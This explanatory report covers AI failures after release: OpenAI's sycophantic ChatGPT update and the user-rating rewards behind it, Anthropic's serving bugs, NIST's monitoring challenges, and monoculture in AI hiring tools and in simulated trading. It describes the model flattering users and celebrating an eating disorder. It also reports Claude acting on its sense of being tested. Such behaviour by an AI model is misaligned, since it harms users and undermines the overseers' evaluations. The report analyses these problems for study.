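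Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and received them.

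OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored its use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so people who noticed odd replies had not been told that the model had changed.

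### How user ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI updates its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the relative weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

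The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people usually rate a reply before they know whether its advice was any good, and they may prefer one that agrees with them. Approval is therefore only a proxy for usefulness, as cost was for illness in the US health care algorithm.

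A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weights matter. Suppose the reward combines a quality score with a user approval score, and w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
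|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours frankness when w is below one third and flattery when it is above. If two teams each added a signal that favours agreeable replies, with a weight of 0.2, either signal would look safe on its own, but together they would make training favour flattery.

OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. The company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much each change contributed, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

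### What the checks measured

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that informed launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

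A separate set of safety tests could block a release. These tests focused on malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack, though they also covered answers about suicide and health. They mostly did not cover excessive encouragement in answers to ordinary questions.

Expert testers also talked with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

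Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how they used the product. The results suggested that people liked the new model.

The A/B test could not independently check the new reward signal, because both relied on users' ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval with flattery, the test would probably have shown higher approval. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether the replies were good for them. OpenAI could have had reviewers judge a sample of replies for excessive agreement, or checked whether the model changed a correct answer when a user objected.

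OpenAI released the model because the numbers were favourable, although a few testers were uneasy about it. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since experienced testers may find something odd in many versions that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every such remark would seldom release anything. But OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what felt wrong without cancelling the update.

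### Did later models improve?

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. It planned to emphasise users' long-term satisfaction more in training.

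*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the August 2025 release of GPT-5, quotes OpenAI results that show less sycophancy. On fixed test conversations, the main GPT-5 model performed nearly three times as well as the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test set for emotional reliance that the company introduced in October.

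These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they predate the models people use now. A 69% fall also leaves nearly a third of the original problem. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the concern that training against flattery people can recognise may leave a subtler kind that they can't. The commentary still considers the change a large short-term improvement because the earlier flattery was so blatant.

### Three bugs in Claude

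OpenAI found and reversed its mistake within a few days, partly because the change reached everyone at once and was easy to recognise. Anthropic took much longer to diagnose faults in August and September 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how bugs in the systems that ran its Claude models made some answers worse, although the models themselves had not changed.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fixes |
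|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model | 4 to 16 September; still under way on Amazon's platform |
| Servers were misconfigured | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4 and 12 September |

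The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they shared traffic between servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the episode.

Random variation made the problem hard to see. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then chooses partly by chance, so the same question can produce a good answer one minute and a poor one the next. Suppose that 10% of answers are normally poor and that every misdirected request also gets a poor answer. The overall share of poor answers would be:

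at 0.8% misdirected: 0.992 × 10% + 0.8% ≈ 10.7%

at 16% misdirected: 0.84 × 10% + 16% = 24.4%

Engineers would need to grade roughly 28,000 answers from before the fault and another 28,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise at the usual level of statistical significance. For the larger rise, about 110 from each period would be enough. Tests would miss the fault if all the answers came from healthy servers, however many were graded. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

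The company's existing tests also did not detect the decline because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may correct it and still pass the test, though a user would have seen the error.

Users noticed, but their reports conflicted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with what looked like a standard traffic change.

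Anthropic's privacy rules limited the investigation further. Engineers could not freely open users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so they often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a bug. Relaxing the rules would speed up diagnosis but expose people's medical questions and business secrets to more staff. Anthropic instead plans to build better tools for investigating the problems people report.

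The compiler bug shows how a repair can uncover an older fault. In December 2024 engineers found that the software occasionally dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. That bug came and went depending on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were on.

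Before OpenAI released the update, favourable user ratings helped to hide a problem that some expert testers had sensed. At Anthropic, by contrast, users correctly reported a problem that internal tests did not detect. A company therefore can't decide in advance whether to trust its users or its tests, and has to investigate when the two conflict.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience in March 2026, when it began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April, traces the complaints to three changes.

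On 4 March the company reduced how long the model reasons by default, because long pauses could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it considered an acceptable trade-off. Users disagreed, and it reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software discard reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep replies short, then withdrew it four days later when broader tests found a 3% drop in performance.

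Several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and trials by employees had all missed the reasoning bug. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now intends to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers.

An AI reviewer might have caught the bug. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its Opus 4.7 model, along with related code for context, the model found the error, though the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered a single bug that engineers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many errors such reviews would catch in ordinary work.

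The delay also damaged trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 bugs. But those bugs were in the systems that run its models, while the 2026 problems came from the coding product built on top of them, so monitoring one layer closely did not protect the other.

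### What practitioners find hard to monitor

These companies built the models they were monitoring and employed specialists to monitor them. Most organisations that use AI have less access and expertise. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider difficulties of monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and people from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories.

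| Category | Main question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A cancer detector misses more tumours after a clinic changes scanners |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Some requests reach the wrong servers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | A chatbot flatters its users |
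| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Criminals use a chatbot to write scams |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | A risk score uses nationality unlawfully |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | People lose skills they no longer practise |

Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean researchers have neglected them. Participants specifically asked how to monitor sycophancy. Their comments show what practitioners struggle with, but not how common each problem is or how much harm it does.

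One of the main difficulties is drift, a gradual change in a system's performance or in the data it receives. For example, a bank trains a fraud detector on card payments, and over the next two years its customers move to a new payment app. The unchanged software now classifies transactions unlike those it was trained on. The bank can quickly see that the mix of payments has changed, but it can't tell how many frauds the detector misses until customers report them, which may take months. Rao and colleagues found that the correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable.

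Detecting a gradual change also requires a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No test score collapsed and pointed to a particular change, and one "little goblin" did no harm, but over several generations of models the habit became hard to miss. Suppose a habit becomes 20% more common with each new version, and engineers investigate only if it rises by 50% from one version to the next. They would never investigate, although after five updates it would be about two and a half times as common:

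1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

Comparing each version with the original would raise the alarm at the third update, when the habit was 73% more common.

Faults can also be hard to trace because the necessary records are often split between computers and companies. When a shop's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, the shop may have the complaint, the model's developer a record of the request, and a cloud provider the server logs. Privacy law and commercial contracts can prevent them from combining these records. When AI agents work in teams, communication delays can make it impossible to record what every agent was doing at the same moment.

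Organisations also share too little about failures. Workshop participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and they were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. According to NIST (2026), monitoring also costs money and needs trained staff, and basic questions, such as how often to do it, remain open.

Tests before release also become less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Monitoring after release may be getting harder too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports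 that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Incident reports and databases

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established that its system probably contributed, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure. The duty will have little practical effect until the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

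Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. OpenAI's April update came before this rule applied. Even under the rule, flattering replies alone would probably not have counted as a serious incident, though a death or serious injury that resulted from them could have. Under either article, a company can report only the faults it has found.

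Public databases cover a wider range of events. Rao and colleagues list the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and an incident tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These are useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened at least once and for finding cases to study. But each uses its own criteria, and all can repeat mistakes from news stories, as the OECD's entry on the Amazon outages probably did.

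The totals in incident databases can't show whether AI is becoming safer. Suppose 1,000 harmful incidents occur one year and the press covers 5% of them, so a database records 50. The next year 800 occur, but journalists are more interested and cover 10%, so the database records 80. Recorded incidents rise by 60% while actual incidents fall by 20%. As with the invented citations, even a complete count would not give a failure rate.

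Incident databases are least suited to recording small harms spread over many people. A database could list the withdrawn ChatGPT update as a single incident, but the entry could not show how many users acted on bad encouragement. Someone who quit a job after ChatGPT praised the plan while the update was live would have had little reason to suspect a software update or to report it to anyone.

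## Job applicants screened by shared software

Rejected job applicants seldom learn whether software played a part in the decision. Someone turned down by 50 employers usually can't tell whether each employer judged them separately or all 50 used the same software. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, may help settle whether a company that sells screening software is liable if the software discriminates. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software does.

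### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools had led employers to reject him for 80 to 100 jobs, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). He claims that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 have since declared that they sent hundreds of applications through Workday's system and that employers rejected nearly all of them.

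The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be discriminatory even if nobody intended it to be. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), they must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that the practice caused it.

One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs allege that another tool learns from an employer's existing staff and favours people like them. If so, its target, resemblance to current staff, is only a proxy for the ability to do the job. Workday told the court that this second tool only connects employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence.

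Workday also told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in dispute, which began in September 2020. That figure reflects how widely employers use the software, but it doesn't measure how many people the AI harmed, because it includes rejections by employers that never switched on the AI features, and one person can submit hundreds of applications. Most applications would fail anyway, since a job with 100 applicants produces at least 99 rejections.

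A long run of rejections is also weak evidence by itself. If someone has a 2% chance of success with each application, and the results are independent, the probability of 100 failures in a row is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

About one in eight such applicants would fail every time even without discrimination. The plaintiffs therefore need statistics covering many applicants, and these can mislead if they combine different jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of applicants for sales jobs and 10% for management jobs, regardless of age. If 80 of 100 younger applicants seek sales jobs and 20 seek management jobs, while the reverse is true of 100 older applicants, the tool recommends 42 younger applicants and 18 older ones, solely because the two groups chose different jobs.

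### The rulings and Workday's defence

Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case proceed. In July 2024 she accepted that a vendor, as well as an employer, could be liable for a tool's discriminatory effects. She distinguished software that takes part in decisions from a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's own criteria and would not make its vendor liable.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, provided that Workday's AI had assessed them and not recommended them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had only a "low bar" to meet at this stage. He had to allege a common practice convincingly, not prove that it was discriminatory. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin answered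 that a "low" match score could count as a denied recommendation, even if the employer made the final decision.

In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three more named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In March 2026 Lin ruled that federal age-discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, though she dismissed some other claims, as HR Dive reported. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July she denied Workday an immediate appeal of the age-discrimination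 ruling.

In June 2026, a judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs therefore cannot use what may be the most direct evidence of how Workday's tools treat different groups of applicants.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and reject the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

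Workday calls the claims false, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. The company describes itself as a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. Each employer chooses which features to use, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever assessed the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could help identify applicants over 40, so a rough analysis might still be possible.

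The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from both groups. If that is right, the AI cannot explain most of the rejections, but such a comparison could easily miss a real effect. If a tool halved an older applicant's chance of success from 2% to 1%, the rejection rate would rise only from 98% to 99%.

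### One error at five employers

Mobley's case concerns one vendor, but algorithmic monoculture also includes employers that use different products whose models behave alike.

Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, and each has a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting the application. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject it is:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125

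If all five use the same tool and it makes the same error each time, the probability is 0.2, or one in five. The expected number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases:

5 × 0.2 = 1 per applicant

The table shows what would happen to 3,125 qualified applicants.

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| No wrongful rejections | 1,024 | 2,500 |
| One to four wrongful rejections | 2,100 | 0 |
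| Five wrongful rejections | 1 | 625 |
| Total wrongful rejections | 3,125 | 3,125 |

With the shared tool, more people avoid wrongful rejection, but 625 have no chance with any of the five employers. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find a 20% error rate in both columns and could not tell the two cases apart. When employers share only some errors, applying to more employers reduces the risk of rejection by all of them, but not below a certain minimum.

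Shared training data can produce the same result without a shared product. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse a rare group of qualified people who may be missing from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career history, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 randomly chosen past applicants. The probability that the data includes nobody from this group is:

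0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Five models trained on that same data would all lack examples of the group. If each model had a separate sample of 1,000, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be only about 0.7% (0.37⁵). One shared sample of 5,000 would have the same chance of missing it, so a large, varied data set can remove some of the danger of sharing. Cohen and colleagues also show that training several models with different random choices can help when those choices cause the error, but not when the data lacks the examples needed.

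### Do different models make different mistakes?

Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an early test in which commercial products often failed on the same cases. Stanford researchers examined nine models over three years, using 11 data sets with 1.7 million data points of text, images and speech. In every setting, the models all succeeded or all failed together more often than their individual accuracy would predict. When one model improved, it mostly helped people whom other models already classified correctly.

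In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested many more models and included a hiring task. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Counting only errors matters because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
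|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

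Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and when a good model errs, it is more likely to choose that answer than an absurd one. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. If the link with accuracy still holds, today's more accurate models may share even more of their errors.

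For the hiring task, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which every firm was filling the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, the share of applicants whom no firm interviewed would be:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

When firms used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If every firm had used the same model, they would all have interviewed the same 25% of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interview. Using several models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but independent decisions would have reduced the number much further. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many were wrongly excluded.

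Human recruiters share prejudices too, so they are the fairest comparison for screening software. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Houser and colleagues, which found that language models' assessments of CVs were more alike than those of human resources professionals.

### Why employers might adopt a tool that leaves them worse off

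Monoculture can also hurt employers. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a more accurate shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall, as Hedden and Raghavan explain in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use either its own algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a somewhat more accurate algorithm available to both.

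If two firms hire in turn from the same applicants and both use the shared algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking that may have led the first to a poor choice. If the firms assess applicants independently, the second firm reassesses everyone who remains and may spot a good applicant the first one missed. This extra information can outweigh the shared algorithm's greater accuracy.

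To illustrate the trap, suppose three applicants are worth 100, 50 and 0 points to an employer. Each pair of applicants that an algorithm puts in the wrong order multiplies the likelihood of that ranking by 0.5 for a firm's own algorithm and by 0.46 for the shared one. The firm's own algorithm therefore ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the shared one 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

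| | Other firm uses its own algorithm | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They average 61.8 points, but would have averaged 62.1 if both had kept their own.

The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and if the shared algorithm were much more accurate, both firms would gain from it. Ballestero and colleagues give a similar example in which half of all applicants are highly productive. They make up 73% of hires if two firms' AI agents assess different material, such as CVs and letters, and 69% if both assess the same material.

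In theory, firms that benefit from being different will look for their own information. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result showing that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. But AI agents may not be good at being different. Ballestero and colleagues gave people and 16 language models simple tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from their partner. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of the same model. This is only indirect evidence about hiring, because naming cities is very different from judging CVs.

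### The case that monoculture does not exclude more people

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Brian Hedden doubt that monoculture increases the risk of systemic exclusion, in which a person or group loses access to a whole kind of opportunity. They dispute the assumption that an applicant rejected by one employer will be rejected by all. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, and every employer uses the same ranking. The first employer hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and so on until the jobs are filled. Ten people end up without work, the same number as if every employer had its own ranking.

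The five-employer example has no such limit. An applicant passes or fails each screening, and the number of people who pass at least one rises from 2,500 to 3,124 when errors become independent. If there are only 2,500 jobs, the additional 624 people could be hired, but the total hired does not change. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a chance to be considered has little value if it doesn't lead to a job, although they concede that an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

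Monoculture could still exclude a particular group, such as older people or one ethnic minority. One algorithm seems more likely to be biased against a group than 90 different ones all are. But people can remain jobless without ranking last everywhere, since someone whom all 90 employers rank second could miss out if each hires a different favourite. Whether a group is safer with one algorithm or many depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a single shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If none has such an extreme bias, a single algorithm cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture occasionally could.

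Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. They reply that a reasonable algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings change. Several algorithms together can keep excluding the same person even when their rankings change. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top choice, leaving B jobless. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is jobless again. Hedden and Raghavan add that one shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct.

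They take more seriously the objection that a shared system may stop collecting information about overlooked people. If the first few recruiters skip someone's profile, a hiring platform may show it less often and never gather the evidence that the person was good. Separate systems give that person several independent chances. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, employers with independent information made better choices than those sharing one equally good source.

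But a single system that combined all the employers' information made the best choices. A system can also deliberately give a chance to candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, who tested such an algorithm on hiring data from a large US company. The algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that chose the candidates with the highest estimated quality.

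The simulated labour market of Kim and colleagues supports part of this defence. When 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, those who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted if all firms used the same model, because the favourites received many offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending more applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find work when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. However, firms that shared a single model were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters thought best.

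### Replies open to the critics

Critics can accept that the number of jobs is fixed and still object to how a shared error distributes them. An applicant whom the tool misjudges may spend months on applications that never had a realistic chance. Hedden and Raghavan's answer about changing rankings works for features that people can change, but it is less convincing if a tool penalises a disability or an employment gap that grows with each rejection.

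In the Workday order, Lin wrote that applicants seeking to stop a discriminatory practice need not show they would have got the job. The injury is the loss of the chance to compete on equal terms. If a tool unfairly marked down people over 40 and employers hired younger people instead, total employment might not change, but the older applicants would still have a claim.

The assumption that the number of jobs is fixed may also be false. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that hiring searches can fail when many firms pursue the same few candidates, and that real applicants don't apply everywhere. Their argument is strongest where a person can take only one of a fixed number of places, as with jobs, mortgages and college admissions. It doesn't automatically extend to medicine or criminal justice. If several hospitals use the same cancer detector and it misses a patient's tumour, no other patient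 benefits.

Critics can also argue that a system is unfair if it shuts people out when this could easily be avoided. The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening, so that the same people do not fail every time. This would help most when applicants have nearly equal scores, since choosing at random between a strong applicant and a clearly unqualified one would risk a bad hire and be unfair to the stronger applicant. Hedden and Raghavan admit that the alternative, combining many employers' judgements in one system, may be impractical because someone would first have to collect them all.

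Vendors could help establish some of the facts in dispute. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have seldom studied errors across several models or across firms that share one. A vendor such as Workday could take qualified people who applied to at least five employers for similar jobs and count how many received a low score every time. If each employer's tool gave low scores to 20% of them, and the errors were independent, about one person in 3,125 would receive only low scores. A much higher share would show that low scores repeat across employers, and checking those people's CVs could show whether the scores were wrong.

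## A simulated stock market of AI traders

Every order in a stock market moves the price, and other traders respond to the new price, so a mistake that many traders share can grow. This doesn't happen when several employers share a model's mistake, because one rejection doesn't cause the next. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in a simulated stock market where language models did the trading. The models kept the price close to the stock's true value when their information was sound, but drove it far away when they all read the same misleading commentary.

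The researchers also found that more capable models traded more alike. They argue that improving each model can therefore make the whole market less stable.

### Two parts of every trade

In the simulation, a stock has a true value that the researchers set. Suppose it is $120 and the price is $100. Anyone who buys the stock pushes its price towards its value, and Ross and colleagues call this part of a trade corrective. But a trader may also buy a little more because the price has been rising, or a little less because cash is short. The researchers treat everything that the gap between value and price does not explain as a remainder:

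trade = λ × gap + remainder

Here λ (lambda) is the number of shares a trader typically buys for each dollar of the gap. If λ is 1.2, the corrective purchase for a $20 gap is 24 shares, so a trader who buys 30 has a remainder of 6.

A remainder can be a sensible response to news rather than a mistake. Its effect on the market depends on what other traders do. If one trader buys six shares too many and another buys six too few, their remainders cancel out, but if both buy six too many, together they push the price away from the stock's value.

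### Why adding traders does not remove a shared error

The variance of the average remainder measures how much of this pressure is left after the traders' differences have cancelled out:

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of traders. σ² is the variance of a single trader's remainder, a measure of how much it changes from one situation to another. ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two traders' remainders.

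The formula comes from adding up N remainders and dividing by N. The variance of the sum has N terms for individual traders, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) terms for pairs of traders, each equal to ρσ². Dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders join the market, but the second does not, because the number of pairs grows almost as fast as N². Ross and colleagues call this second term the risk floor.

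They estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48:

ρ = 0.010 ÷ 0.021 ≈ 0.48

| Number of traders | Variance at this correlation | Variance if traders were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The first ten traders remove nearly all the variance that numbers can remove, and the next 90 make almost no difference.

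### Do better models trade more alike?

In the first experiment, seven language models each responded to 64 market situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each situation, removed the part explained by the gap between price and value, and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

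Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with a general knowledge and reasoning test or with a public ranking based on users' preferences. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Both results match the 2025 study of correlated errors in language models. If these results hold in real markets, a regulator could not solve the problem just by requiring firms to use different suppliers.

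The 21 pairs are weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent observations would be, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect a large part of the result. Several of the seven models were also small and cheap, such as GPT-5-nano.

A higher correlation does not by itself mean a higher floor. Suppose each trader's remainder has a shared part with a variance of 0.010 and a random part with a variance of 0.011. The correlation is 0.010 ÷ 0.021, or 0.48. If a better model is less erratic and its random part falls to 0.002, the correlation rises to 0.83:

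0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.002) ≈ 0.83

The floor is still 0.010, because the shared part has not changed. The better models trade more alike, but the market is no riskier. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs any fall in variance. They show that correlation rises with capability, but not how the variance changes, so their first experiment does not establish that better models raise the floor.

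### Sound and misleading information

The second experiment had the models trade one stock for 100 rounds. The stock's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. In each round the models saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise signal of the true value. The other participants were noise traders, which bought and sold at random, and a market maker, which quoted prices. The price rose or fell in proportion to net purchases per trader.

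As language models replaced more of the noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. This happened with all three models tested, in five runs of each set-up. Agreement between traders helped here because they agreed on something true.

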